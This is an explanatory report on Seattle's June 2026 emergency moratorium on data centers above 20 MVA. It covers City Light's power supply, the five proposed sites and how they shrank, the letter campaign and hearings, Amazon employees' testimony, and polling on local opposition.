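# Seattle's 2026 Moratorium on Large Data Centers

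## Seattle's decision and the terms needed to follow it

On 9 June 2026 the Seattle City Council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium on large data centers, defined as those with an electrical capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting, processing or approving a kind of permit application. Mayor Katie Wilson signed the measure, Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026), on 11 June, and it took effect that day because the council had declared an emergency. It lapses after 365 days, on 11 June 2027, unless the council ends it sooner or renews it, which the council can do for six months at a time. As of early December 2026, the moratorium is about half over.

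The council acted after four companies approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about building five data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 megawatts (MW). The city's existing data centers, which are smaller, may keep operating and may expand within limits.

### What a data center is

A data center is a building used mainly to house servers, the computers that store and process data. The servers sit on tall frames of shelves called racks. A data center also has cooling equipment, batteries, and generators for when the grid fails. South Seattle Emerald's *Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (2026) describes a visit to one that the company DataBank runs just south of Seattle. One hall held nearly 1,000 servers. Chilled water under a perforated floor cooled the air around them, and four loud generators stood outside behind a wall.

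Data centers are much older than the AI boom. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion essay against the ban, points out that video calls, hospital records, 911 dispatch and payroll all depend on them.

Most of the 18 data centers in that Tukwila park are colocation data centers, where the owner rents out space, power, cooling and security to many customers who bring their own servers. Councilmember Eddie Lin, who sponsored the moratorium, defended Seattle's small colocation sites in Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) because emergency call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer researchers use them. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually built for a single cloud or AI company. Colocation is a business arrangement, while hyperscale mostly refers to size, so a big enough colocation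 building could need as much power as a hyperscale one. The ordinance avoids this problem by setting its threshold by electrical capacity, regardless of who owns the servers.

AI is the main reason for the jump in size. Training a large AI model, or running one for millions of users, takes thousands of specialized processors working at once. Each draws far more power than the chip in an ordinary server, and operators pack them close together because they exchange data constantly. A single new site can need as much power as a cluster of older ones. The 17 Tukwila data centers that publish their capacity could together draw 80 to 113 MW, or roughly 5 to 7 MW each. Most of the new data centers that developers want to build in California are between 50 and 99 MW, according to *Overview of large load trends* (2026) by Ava Community Energy, a public electricity supplier that serves Oakland. Seattle's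 five proposals averaged 74 MW.

It is unclear how many small data centers Seattle already has. When Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck asked council staff in May 2026, none could give a definite answer. Kim's *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle* and GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* both give the usual figure of about 30. But the website Data Center Map, which South Seattle Emerald consulted, shows at least a dozen in Seattle and another 18 in the Tukwila park. Those add up to 30, so the usual figure may cover all of City Light's territory and not the city alone.

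Seattle's best-known data centers are downtown. Equinix and DataBank both operate in the Westin Building, where many internet networks connect to one another, and Baxtel's *DataBank Westin SEA1* lists sites of H5, Lumen, Digital Fortress and TierPoint within a mile of it. The council's findings in the ordinance place all the city's existing data centers downtown. That is nearly right, but TierPoint's is near the Space Needle in KOMO Plaza, which CoStar's *Amazon's hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development* places in the Queen Anne district. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs a data center in Seattle itself.

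### Megawatts and megavolt-amperes

A megawatt measures the power a site actually uses at a given moment. It equals 1,000 kilowatts (kW), and a site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A megavolt-ampere measures the electrical capacity a site's equipment must have.

The two differ because the grid runs on alternating current. Some of that current flows back and forth between the grid and the customer's equipment without doing any work, yet cables and transformers have to be big enough for all of it. Engineers call the useful share the power factor:

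power in MW = capacity in MVA × power factor

The moratorium's threshold of 20 MVA equals 19 MW at a power factor of 0.95, a plausible value for a modern data center. CoStar treated 20 MVA as 20 MW, which is close enough for most purposes.

The gap between capacity and use causes more confusion. Kim reported that the five proposed data centers could, at full capacity, use nearly ten times as much power as the 30 existing ones, which implies that the existing ones use about 40 MW in all. Customers rarely run at their maximum, so the five would probably have drawn less than 369 MW, but a utility still has to plan for the full amount.

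### Seattle City Light

City Light is a department of the city government, funded by its customers' payments rather than taxes. In 2024 it served about 983,000 people, according to the utility's *Fingertip Facts*. Households made up nine-tenths of its customers but bought only a third of its electricity; businesses and industry bought the rest.

Seattle City Light's average load is about 1,100 MW, though the figure depends on where it is measured. Customers bought 8.94 million MWh in 2024, an average of 1,020 MW. The utility's dams and long-term contracts supplied 9.85 million MWh, or 1,120 MW, but some of that was lost in the power lines and some went to other utilities. Demand in the highest hour of the year is nearly double the average. During a cold snap on 12 January 2024, Seattle City Light (2025) recorded a new system peak of 2,027 MW. The five proposals' combined demand would have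 equalled about a third of the average load and a little under a fifth of that peak.

City Light gets most of its power from rivers. It owns seven hydroelectric plants. The largest by far is Boundary Dam on the Pend Oreille River, followed by Ross, Gorge and Diablo on the Skagit. Together the seven can generate 2,048 MW, almost exactly the record peak, but there is seldom enough water to run every turbine. In 2024 they averaged about 517 MW, a quarter of their capacity. Seattle City Light's *Integrated Resource Plan 2026* (2026), the utility's 20-year supply plan, attributes 46% of that year's supply to the dams. Another 43% came from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the output of federal dams in the Northwest.

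City Light sells surplus power on the wholesale market when water is plentiful and buys power there when it is not. Drought and low snowpack in recent years have made these purchases expensive. Kim reported that they used up the utility's reserve, which helped raise customers' rates. Bills included a 4% surcharge from 2024 to refill the reserve, which ended on 31 March 2026, according to staff in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* (2026). City Light will become more exposed to dry years. Bonneville now sends it a fixed amount of energy each month, but from October 2028, under a new contract, about half of that supply will vary with the water in the federal system.

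City Light expected to run short of power even before anyone proposed the five data centers. For its supply plan, it tested its current resources against 870 combinations of past weather and river conditions. Its standard allows one day in ten years on which it cannot meet all demand. By 2030, the current resources would fall short on two days in ten years, and by 2035, on 20 days. The test used a demand forecast from November 2024, which included some data center growth but was made before requests from data centers climbed.

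City Light's territory also extends beyond Seattle. According to Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026), it includes parts of seven nearby cities: Shoreline and Lake Forest Park to the north, and Tukwila, Renton, Burien, SeaTac and Normandy Park to the south. It also includes some unincorporated areas of King County. The moratorium applies only within Seattle, so a developer could still apply to build a 50 MW data center in Tukwila and ask City Light to power it. That project would be subject to the utility's large-load policy, which took effect in July 2026 and sets terms for data centers requesting 10 MVA or more of new or expanded service anywhere in its territory.

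### Why the "homes powered" figures disagree

News stories and official statements often convert a data center's demand into a number of homes, but the highest conversion rate is almost eight times the lowest. In the table, figures in MVA are converted to megawatts at a power factor of 0.95.

| Who made the comparison | What it equates | Power per home |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle City Light | 10 MVA and 2,000 homes | 4.75 kW |
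| Seattle City Light | 87 MW of solar farms and 24,000 homes | 3.6 kW |
| Seattle City Council | 369 MW and 300,000 homes | 1.2 kW |
| The Seattle Times | 20 MVA and 16,000 homes | 1.2 kW |
| CoStar | 20 MW and up to 20,000 homes | 1.0 kW |
| South Seattle Emerald | 80 MW and 94,000 homes | 0.85 kW |
| Ava Community Energy | 1 MW at 80% load and 1,300 Oakland homes | 0.6 kW |

City Light sold 3,073,143 MWh to 460,925 residential customers in 2024, or 6.67 MWh each. Over the 8,784 hours of that leap year, this is an average of 0.76 kW per customer. At that rate, a continuous 369 MW would match the use of about 486,000 homes, more than City Light serves, so the council's figure of 300,000 is low for Seattle. The council gave no basis for its figure, which works out to about 1.2 kW per home. That is close to the average for American homes, which the council may have used.

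The solar comparison looks like an outlier only because solar farms produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud. At 0.76 kW each, 24,000 homes need about 18 MW on average. That is about a fifth of the farms' rated 87 MW, which is an ordinary yield for solar panels.

That leaves City Light's 10 MVA for 2,000 homes, or 5 kW each before the conversion. This figure is too far from the others to be explained just by City Light counting homes at their peak use and everyone else counting them at their average. City Light's peak is only about twice its average load, but its figure per home is about four times the council's and six times what its residential customers actually use. Even dividing the entire record peak of 2,027 MW among households, with nothing left for offices, hospitals or factories, would give only 4.4 kW per home.

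City Light has not explained the figure, but it may be based on the most that a single house can draw, with the heating, oven and clothes dryer all on at once. Engineers need that number to size the equipment on a street. Multiplying it by thousands of homes overstates their combined use, because they don't all reach their maximum at the same time.

In Seattle, one megawatt of steady demand equals the average use of about 1,300 homes, and a data center at the 20 MVA threshold, running at full capacity, uses as much as about 25,000 homes. The share of City Light's total load is a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on how a home is defined.

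### Who does what in the city government

The city council is the legislative branch, which passes the city's laws and approves City Light's rates. It has nine members, seven elected by district and two citywide. The mayor signs or vetoes legislation the council passes and runs the executive branch, whose departments carry it out.

The moratorium's work plan, the attachment to the ordinance that sets out studies and deadlines, assigns tasks to four of those departments. The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections, which handles permit applications, is to propose zoning and building standards for data centers. City Light has to work out how to keep the cost of serving data centers off other customers' electricity bills. Seattle Public Utilities, which runs the water system, has to do the same for water bills. The Office of Sustainability and Environment leads work on a community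 benefits framework, a set of voluntary or required commitments that a developer would make to the surrounding area.

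## The five data center proposals of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 The Seattle Times reported that four companies had approached City Light about building five large data centers. Together the centers could draw up to 369 MW, about a third of the city's average use. City Light would not name the companies or the sites. Over the next three weeks two of the companies dropped out, which cut the total to 249 MW before the council had introduced any legislation.

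Kim's figure of nearly ten times the power of the 30 existing data centers seems to compare the new sites' maximum demand with the existing sites' actual use. If City Light's count of 30 includes the Tukwila data centers, which have a capacity of at least 80 MW, the five proposals had less than five times the capacity of the existing sites.

### Why developers were looking at a city

Developers usually build large data centers where land and electricity are cheap, often far from any big city. In Washington, many of them chose Quincy, a small town with inexpensive power from dams on the Columbia River. But developers have used up the available power in many such places. Pat Lynch, who leads the data center team at the real estate firm CBRE, told Kim that availability had become as important as cost.

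GeekWire noted in April that this shortage has pushed developers toward cities that own their utilities. Seattle's dams often generate more electricity than the city needs, which makes it look especially attractive, but City Light had little to offer because it already expected shortages by 2030.

### What worried City Light

Andy Strong, the City Light executive responsible for engineering and project delivery, worried about having enough staff as well as enough electricity. "We only have so many engineers," he told Kim, and only so many project managers. A large new customer may need its own lines, transformers or even a substation, and the people who design those also serve the utility's other customers.

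According to Kim, the utility already needs to nearly double its maximum generation by 2033 to keep up with population growth, electric vehicles and the switch from gas to electric heating. Strong described other sources of demand, including university expansions and the Port of Seattle's plans to electrify, in KIRO 7's *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates*.

Buying power elsewhere would only partly solve the problem, because the power still has to reach Seattle. Seattle City Light's slide deck *Future State and Our Customers* reports that about 1,100 MW of resources depend on Bonneville's transmission lines. Nearly all of the utility's market purchases depend on them too. A data center that found its own supplier in eastern Washington would probably need space on the same lines.

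City Light doesn't expect new large customers to help the grid in return. Its communications director, Julie Moore, told South Seattle Emerald in July that serving them would cost significantly more than serving existing customers. Burkhard Englert, who chairs the computer science department at Seattle University, pointed out to the same outlet that data centers are large, steady and predictable customers, which utilities like. He also agreed that they can force a utility to build power plants and lines years before anyone else needs them. Which effect matters more depends on how much spare capacity a utility has, and City Light had very little.

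Seattle City Light had partly anticipated the proposals. Its *Strategic Investments for Long-Term Reliability* (2025), a presentation to a council committee on 5 December, listed data centers among the large customers for which the utility would have to invest in transmission. They appeared on the same line of a slide as the University of Washington and CenTrio, an energy company, with no number of sites or megawatts.

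### How the names came out

City Light told Kim that it could not identify the companies or locations because it had signed nondisclosure agreements. Developers often want such agreements while they compare sites, because a landowner who hears about a planned data center can raise the price and a competitor can pursue the same land or power.

About a week later, Strong told KIRO Newsradio that the companies included Prologis, Equinix and Sabey. It is unclear why he could name them after the utility had said it couldn't, though the companies may have given permission.

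Prologis, of San Francisco, is a real estate company that specializes in warehouses and other logistics property. It owns a lot of industrial land around Seattle, some with old buildings ready for redevelopment (Miller, 2026, *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area*). Equinix, of Redwood City, California, is a data center company whose clients include Amazon Web Services. Sabey is a family-run developer in Tukwila that builds data centers for multiple tenants, mostly around Quincy. None of the three is well known in AI, but Strong said they could be working with big technology firms, which would be the real users of the power.

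The fourth company, which had already canceled its plans when Strong spoke, is still unknown. He said it wasn't Microsoft, but he couldn't rule out that it had been working with Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft both denied being the company, according to *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*, a Seattle Times story reprinted by Government Technology.

City Light disclosed less about the sites. Jenn Strang, its media relations manager, gave only three general areas in South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026) on 25 April: SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown; Boulevard Park, just beyond Seattle's southern boundary; and Tukwila. She said the developers had picked the addresses and City Light had no say in them. Sundberg (2026) reported in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* that the exact addresses were still secret a month later.

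People also objected to the secrecy around the proposals. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle, a climate group, complained that residents had learned of them from a newspaper. Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026) records that several people at the panel's 22 April meeting also called for more openness about data center agreements. The panel advises the utility on its rates and strategic plan, and one of its members represents Sabey. Six of the nine people who commented objected to Sabey's representation on the panel, some because, they said, federal immigration authorities were leasing office space at its properties. There was also a conflict of interest, since the rates under review included new terms for large data centers and Sabey was asking to build one.

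State legislators are discussing a ban on nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies, according to Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026). They have not finished drafting the bill.

### How firm the proposals were

The proposals were inquiries, and none of the companies had committed to anything. To help them decide whether to go on, City Light was running what it calls a cluster study, in which its engineers work out how they might supply a group of prospective customers and roughly what that would cost. Strong described the designs to KIRO 7 as "very preliminary, very speculative".

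City Light had sent the companies cost estimates for the necessary grid upgrades shortly before Kim's report. They expected to decide within two or three months whether to formally apply for service. Strang confirmed on 25 April that none had filed a service request and that there were no permits or service agreements. Mayor Wilson wrote in *Statement on data centers* that Seattle had not authorized or permitted any new data centers.

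Market analysts told Kim that data center companies propose far more projects than they build, probably because they are shopping around for the best terms. The Daily Herald reported that Snohomish PUD, the public utility just north of City Light's territory, had received an average of four inquiries a year from large customers over five years, for between 3.5 and 150 MW each. The utility serves or will serve nine such customers, and the biggest needs 20 MW, about a quarter of the average for Seattle's five proposals.

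The pattern is more extreme in Texas. In May 2026, large customers were waiting to connect more than 180,000 MW of demand to the Texas utility Oncor, according to *Speed to Power* (Frick, 2026). That is about twice the record demand on the state's main grid, so most of those projects can't be built soon.

Part of the problem is double counting. Suppose a developer wants one 80 MW data center and asks three utilities about it. Each utility may add 80 MW to its forecast, for a total of 240 MW, although the developer will build at most 80 MW. In draft findings, the Washington Department of Revenue (2025) warned of double counting and said it could lead to unnecessary infrastructure that customers would have to pay for. Utilities have trouble correcting for it because developers seldom tell them about other candidate sites. According to a presentation published by NARUC, the national association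 of state utility regulators, planners were only starting to ask.

If all five data centers had been built, they would probably have used less than their maximum power. At 80% of that maximum, the level Ava Community Energy assumed in its comparison with Oakland homes, they would have averaged 295 MW, about 27% of City Light's average load.

So the 369 MW was an upper limit on what might be built and a poor forecast of actual construction. City Light still had reason to take it seriously, because one average-sized project would have added 74 MW, and engineers spent time studying the proposals whether or not anyone built them.

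### From 369 MW to 249 MW

The unnamed company withdrew within a week of Kim's report. City Light did not announce how much power the company had requested, but the later totals imply 52 MW. Sabey confirmed on 30 April that it was also withdrawing, and said it had requested 68 MW.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Companies | Sites | Maximum demand | Share of City Light's average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
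| 10 April | The Seattle Times reports the proposals | 4 | 5 | 369 MW | 34% |
| By 17 April | Unnamed company leaves | 3 | 4 | 317 MW | 29% |
| 30 April | Sabey confirms its withdrawal | 2 | 3 | 249 MW | 23% |

News of Sabey's withdrawal emerged after the public had sent tens of thousands of messages and just before three councilmembers announced they would propose a moratorium. The headline on the Government Technology reprint connected the two events. Sabey gave a different explanation, saying it knew about the discussions in Seattle but that "internal design constraints" had made the project impractical.

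Sabey's explanation is plausible, though a company might prefer not to admit that public opposition had made it withdraw. Sabey wanted the power for its existing campus in Tukwila, where a Seattle moratorium would not have applied. City Light's new contract terms would have applied there, and the utility's cost estimate may also have mattered, but Sabey mentioned neither.

The unnamed company left without giving a public reason, at about the time the mayor first raised the possibility of a moratorium and nearly two weeks before councilmembers announced one. It too had just learned what the grid upgrades might cost.

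### Which of the five the moratorium affected

Only three of the five proposals remained by the time of the June vote, but some accounts give the impression that the council halted five data centers. The Registry's *Seattle Halts New Large Data Centers With Emergency One-Year Moratorium* put the 369 MW in its headline. Gizmodo's *Seattle Passes Most Symbolically Potent Data Center Moratorium Yet* described the companies as "beginning work" on five projects, when they were still waiting to see if the projects made sense.

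At least two of the five proposed sites were outside Seattle. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) placed all five within the city limits. The mistake was easy to make because Kim's report, written while the sites were secret, described data centers coming to "Seattle proper". Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* more carefully put them "in the Seattle area".

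Sabey's site was in Tukwila. Equinix and Prologis were still considering three sites on 26 May, and Sundberg placed two of them in SoDo and one in Tukwila. The unnamed company's site was probably the one in Boulevard Park, since none of the other four was there. If so, only two of the five proposals were inside Seattle, where the council controls zoning.

The moratorium could therefore have blocked at most two proposals, and neither company had applied for service from City Light. Nobody has published how the 249 MW is divided among the three sites. An even split would put 166 MW in SoDo, less than half of the original 369 MW.

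Equinix and Prologis had expected to decide by about early July, but they do not appear to have announced a decision. Since 11 June, new rules have barred them from applying for a data center above 20 MVA in SoDo. The ban does not cover the Tukwila project, and Tukwila had no data center law of its own in July. A developer there would still have to accept City Light's new terms, which may be enough to deter one.

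One of the SoDo proposals may have survived under another name. In October, Krieg (2026) reported in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* that two large projects could go ahead because their developers had filed plans before the ban. They are Digital Realty's downtown building and a nine-story data center in SoDo. Krieg did not link the SoDo project to Equinix or Prologis, and it may be unrelated to the original five proposals.

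## The letter campaign, the hearings and the 9–0 vote

The campaign against the five proposals began on 16 April, six days after Kim's report. Three local groups organized it: 350 Seattle, an activist group called Troublemakers, and the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). Sundberg reported that they had already been holding panels about AI in Seattle since the fall of 2025 and helping people elsewhere in Washington fight large data centers. Lauren Redfield of Seattle DSA, for instance, had worked with communities in Walla Walla and Wenatchee.

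Their main tool was 350 Seattle's online form for emailing the mayor and the council, *No New Data Centers in Seattle*. On that page, 350 Seattle called for a moratorium but also urged officials to reject the five data centers and "any future ones", which would amount to a permanent ban. It warned of higher electricity rates and emissions, and threats to the water supply and the grid.

350 Seattle wrongly claimed that the five data centers would need 30 times as much energy as the existing local ones. Kim's figure was nearly ten times. The organizers may have confused the ratio with the number of existing data centers, which is about 30.

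Evan Sutton of Troublemakers made a TikTok video about the proposals, and it had more than 32,000 views by 18 April. He told FOX 13 Seattle (*Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals*) that the companies wanted Seattle's cheap hydropower and that electricity rates had soared everywhere they had built.

### How many people wrote

Published counts of the emails range from 37,000 to more than 100,000 because each is a running total from a different date. KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* reported 37,000 after about 30 hours. Sutton's count on 18 April was 54,000, and the Seattle Times story that Government Technology reprinted still used that figure around 30 April, when it was well out of date. 350 Seattle put the total above 80,000 in its May newsletter. Krieg gave 85,000 in *Seattle City Council Announces Data Center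 Moratorium*, a story from early May, and again in June.

These are counts of messages, and far fewer people sent them. 350 Seattle ran the form on Action Network, a website for online campaigns. Each time someone fills in a form, the site emails every official on the organizer's list, and the sender can't choose among them, according to Friends of the Earth's *Creating a Letter Campaign*. Action Network's *Downloading the target report* says the site counts the letters to each official and adds them up. If the list was the mayor and the nine councilmembers, each person who filled in the form added ten to the total.

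| Date in 2026 | Messages so far | Reported by | People, at ten messages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 April | 37,000 | KIRO 7 | 3,700 |
| 18 April | 54,000 | FOX 13 Seattle | 5,400 |
| About 1 May | 80,000 | 350 Seattle | 8,000 |
| Early May | 85,000 | Krieg | 8,500 |
| 20 May | 93,270 | Sundberg | 9,327 |
| 9 June | 98,000 | GeekWire | 9,800 |

Lin's office provides a good check. The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium* (2026) reports that, according to the office, Lin had received more than 10,000 emails from residents in favor of the moratorium, about a tenth of the total. The one exact count, 93,270, is also divisible by ten, though there is a one in ten chance of that happening by coincidence.

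So roughly 10,000 people wrote, or fewer if some filled in the form more than once. That is about 1% of the people City Light serves. Common Dreams was wrong to report that over 98,000 residents had sent letters. Lin accurately spoke of "thousands of Seattleites" in April, but by the June vote he was saying the council had heard from tens of thousands of residents.

More than half of the messages arrived in the first three days. In May, 350 Seattle told its supporters that the organizers were still asking for more because people inside the city government had said the number of messages was motivating elected officials. The group wanted to reach 100,000 messages, and its *Data Center Resistance* reports that it did.

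### The letter from 26 groups

On 19 May a coalition of organizations sent the council a separate letter. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, had organized the letter with the People's Tech Project and the three groups behind the email campaign. Food & Water Watch's *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported 26 signers, but the letter lists 27. Common Dreams reported that the number of endorsers later passed 50.

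The signers included two large unions: the Seattle Education Association and UNITE HERE Local 8, which represents hospitality workers. Others, such as a consignment shop and an arts studio, were much smaller. In their letter, published by Food & Water Watch (2026), the signers noted that City Light had raised rates by more than 14% in four years and projected further increases of 7–11% a year through 2032. They argued that adding data centers would make it harder to pay for the switch away from fossil fuels.

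The letter was more moderate than 350 Seattle's web page. The signers wanted time to consider "under what circumstances, if any," new data centers would benefit the city, which left open the possibility that some might.

### From the mayor's statement to the signature

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 April | Mayor Wilson posts on Facebook that the city is exploring a moratorium |
| 30 April | Councilmembers Lin and Juarez and Council President Hollingsworth announce that they will propose one |
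| 19 May | The council introduces the moratorium as Council Bill 121214 |
| 20 May | Two council committees discuss the proposals and hear public comment |
| 3 June | The Land Use and Sustainability Committee approves the bill 5–0 |
| 9 June | The full council passes it 9–0 |
| 11 June | Wilson signs it as Ordinance 127447 |
| 15 July | The city holds the public hearing required after an emergency moratorium |

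Wilson told The Guardian that she first heard of the proposals from the Seattle Times story. Some council members had been thinking about data centers for longer. In April, Hollingsworth told Krieg (*Seattle To Explore Moratorium On Data Centers*) that Debora Juarez, who chairs the committee that oversees City Light, had been working on the issue for three months. At about the same time as the mayor, Lin and Rinck also said they were exploring a moratorium.

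On 1 May, *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026) described a moratorium on new or expanded data centers of 10 MW or more. The version that passed had a threshold of 20 MVA, about twice as high.

The council considered two measures together. The moratorium went through Lin's land use committee, and Resolution 32204, which sets out the policies the council wants the city to develop, through Juarez's Parks and City Light Committee. According to tldrgov's *Parks and City Light Committee* (2026), Juarez's committee took up the resolution on 3 June, at the meeting where it approved City Light's supply plan.

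The process took 62 days from the first news report to the mayor's signature. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Krieg that the council had moved "much faster than council normally moves", and joked that three of its members were competing for credit. It helped that the moratorium was temporary, that no company had yet applied for service, and that nobody was publicly lobbying against it.

### What people said at the hearings

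The Guardian reported that more than 50 residents spoke for the moratorium on 20 May and none against it. That count must combine two meetings, a morning session and the afternoon meeting of Juarez's committee. City Council Transcripts' *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026) shows that 39 people had signed up for the morning session, where each got one minute. About 18 of them discussed data centers, all critically. Most of the others came to argue about a bill that would limit environmental appeals.

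Electricity prices came up often. Jake Douglas of UNITE HERE Local 8 said home electric bills in Portland had risen 50% in a few years, and blamed data centers for nearly all of the increase. He didn't give a source, and utilities also raise rates for other reasons, such as wildfire costs and new power lines. Audrey Wang Gosselin, an electrical engineer on 350 Seattle's board, argued that the grid wasn't ready for such large customers.

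Steve Rubstello wanted the city to deter data centers by charging properly for power and water and enforcing its noise limits. He said residents pay higher rates than City Light's other customers, even though they own the utility.

Neil Patel, a Georgetown Business Association board member who had worked at Google and Amazon, said that a well-designed data center needs very few people on site, so replacing a workshop or warehouse with one means fewer jobs and fewer customers for nearby businesses. That matters in Seattle because industrial land is scarce.

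Some speakers wanted to change the bill. Emily Johnson and Lauren Redfield objected to a finding in the draft that data centers contribute to economic growth. Johnson argued that new data centers exist to run large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while medical research mostly relies on smaller, specialized systems. Redfield worried that the city would commit power and water to an industry that might not prove profitable.

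A few of the arguments were weak. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch cited an estimate that American data centers could use 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling. The national figure is of little help in estimating water use in Seattle, which would depend on the cooling systems, the climate and the number of data centers. Another speaker called data centers "mass surveillance centers" and linked them to the history of genocide.

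GeekWire reported that more than 50 people testified at the council's vote on 9 June, and none spoke in favor of data centers. Many said the moratorium didn't go far enough. Members of the congressional campaign of Kshama Sawant, a socialist and former council member, held signs that also called for an end to AI layoffs.

### Amazon's employees and the complaint against the company

Some of the most widely reported testimony came from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a group of current and former Amazon workers. Three members spoke at committee meetings on 3 June, and members spoke again on 9 June. They wanted the city to require renewable energy and protections for workers, and to include tech workers in writing the rules, none of which required a ban. One engineer asked for local governments to set the terms for new data centers together with the community, according to WIRED's *Amazon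 Employees Show Up to City Council Meetings to Demand Limits* (2026). The group's organizers told WIRED they did not believe that workers at any big tech company had publicly called for data center regulation before.

They connected data centers to layoffs as well as to the climate. Patrick Schloesser, a software engineer at Amazon Web Services, said that Amazon was spending $200 billion on capital in 2026, mostly for data centers and AI, after laying off 30,000 corporate employees in eight months. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that "Big Tech is desperate to build as much compute capacity as it can".

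Halverson of The Seattle Times reported that each of the three employees began their testimony by mentioning the city law that protects employees from retaliation. On 10 June, the day after the council's vote, Amazon called them into unexpected meetings with its human resources staff, according to AI Directory. The employees say the staff told them they were under investigation and could lose their jobs. Hoodline's *Amazon engineers say they were grilled after Seattle City Hall testimony* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg story, adds that Amazon asked how they had organized their testimony and whether anyone had paid them.

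The three filed a complaint with the Seattle Office for Civil Rights. Their lawyers wrote that there was "no question" Amazon had opened the investigations because of the testimony, Carrier Management (2026) reported. Amazon had fired two of the group's leaders in 2020 for what the company said were policy violations, according to the same article.

Amazon's public position on the testimony, given to reporters before the employees made their accusation, was that "we respect our colleagues' right to voice their opinions". Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *We're pushing back on Amazon's illegal intimidation and we need your help* now quotes that statement against the company.

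The description of the meetings comes from the employees, but the timing supports it. An employer may legitimately check whether its staff have claimed to speak for it, but *3 Amazon Workers Say They're Under Investigation for Speaking Out* reports that these employees introduced themselves as members of the group and did not claim to represent Amazon. Two colleagues who spoke at later council meetings said they had received no notice of an investigation, so Amazon may not have pursued everyone who testified. It is unclear how the complaint ended.

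### Where the councilmembers disagreed

The vote was unanimous, but the councilmembers wanted different things. Juarez, who sponsored the resolution, was the most hostile to data centers by the end. At the first committee discussion in May, she said the council wouldn't want businesses to think it had no interest in AI. On 9 June she drew cheers by saying she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could. In a milder written statement that day, she stressed that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers".

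Juarez, an enrolled member of the Blackfeet Nation, was particularly concerned about water. She told The Guardian that data centers could threaten the treaty and water rights of Indigenous groups near Seattle, and that the city had consulted tribal lawyers about how to regulate the facilities.

In the Seattle City Council's April announcement, Lin called for rules that would prohibit "mega data centers" unless they could be economically and environmentally sustainable. He pointed out that South Seattle, part of which he represents, already has more pollution and hotter summers than the rest of the city. But he also defended the city's smaller data centers and sponsored an amendment that lets them expand during the moratorium. Jones told Krieg, in *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers*, that this "invalidates a large amount" of the moratorium's purpose.

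Bob Kettle came closest to defending data centers. At the June vote he distinguished hyperscale projects from "traditional data centers", and described one downtown that heats about half a dozen nearby buildings and supports the city's first responders. His amendment to Resolution 32204, which the council adopted unanimously, specified that AI was driving the demand for hyperscale data centers in particular, and directed the city to study how much government, healthcare and education depend on the existing ones. The amendment didn't change the ban, but made it harder for the city to treat all data centers alike in its studies.

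Hollingsworth, who sponsored the moratorium with Lin, was also cautious. "We're not trying to hinder growth in our city," she said at the May hearing, as quoted in GeekWire's *Data center resistance comes home to Seattle*. Mayor Wilson told The Guardian it was unclear whether Seattle would ever want a large data center, and suggested the city might demand investments in affordable housing or transit in return for approving one.

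### Did the campaign represent Seattle?

People who write to a council or take a weekday off to testify usually feel strongly, and the organizers had recruited many of them in this case. The emails and hearings are good evidence of how strongly some residents opposed data centers, but not of how many residents agreed with them.

National polls suggest most did. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 27% were in favor. Gallup conducted the poll on 2–18 March 2026, before the Seattle proposals were public. Opposition was lower in the West, at 63%, but higher among Democrats, who dominate Seattle's politics, and about the same among city residents as among other Americans.

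A random group of 50 Americans would therefore include about 13 people who favored a local data center, but none of the 50 people who testified on 9 June did.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported 49% opposition in February and March, far below Gallup's figure for nearly the same weeks. Most of that gap seems to come from Annenberg letting people answer that they neither supported nor opposed data centers. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as Gallup's 72%. By June and July, Annenberg's overall figure for opposition had risen to 61%, with 14% in support.

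Annenberg's results are also relevant to whether a city with many tech workers would view data centers differently. Heavy AI users were more optimistic about AI's effects on the country, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who didn't use AI.

A survey by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs and startups, is harder to reconcile with these. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) reported that 38% of the survey's nearly 7,000 respondents would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, but 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one. The moratorium result is the most relevant to Seattle because the council was voting on a pause. Someone who would accept a data center on good terms could still want the city to set those terms first.

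None of these polls measured opinion in Seattle itself. Together they make it likely that more residents supported the moratorium than opposed it, but the near-total agreement at the hearings was not representative of residents as a whole.

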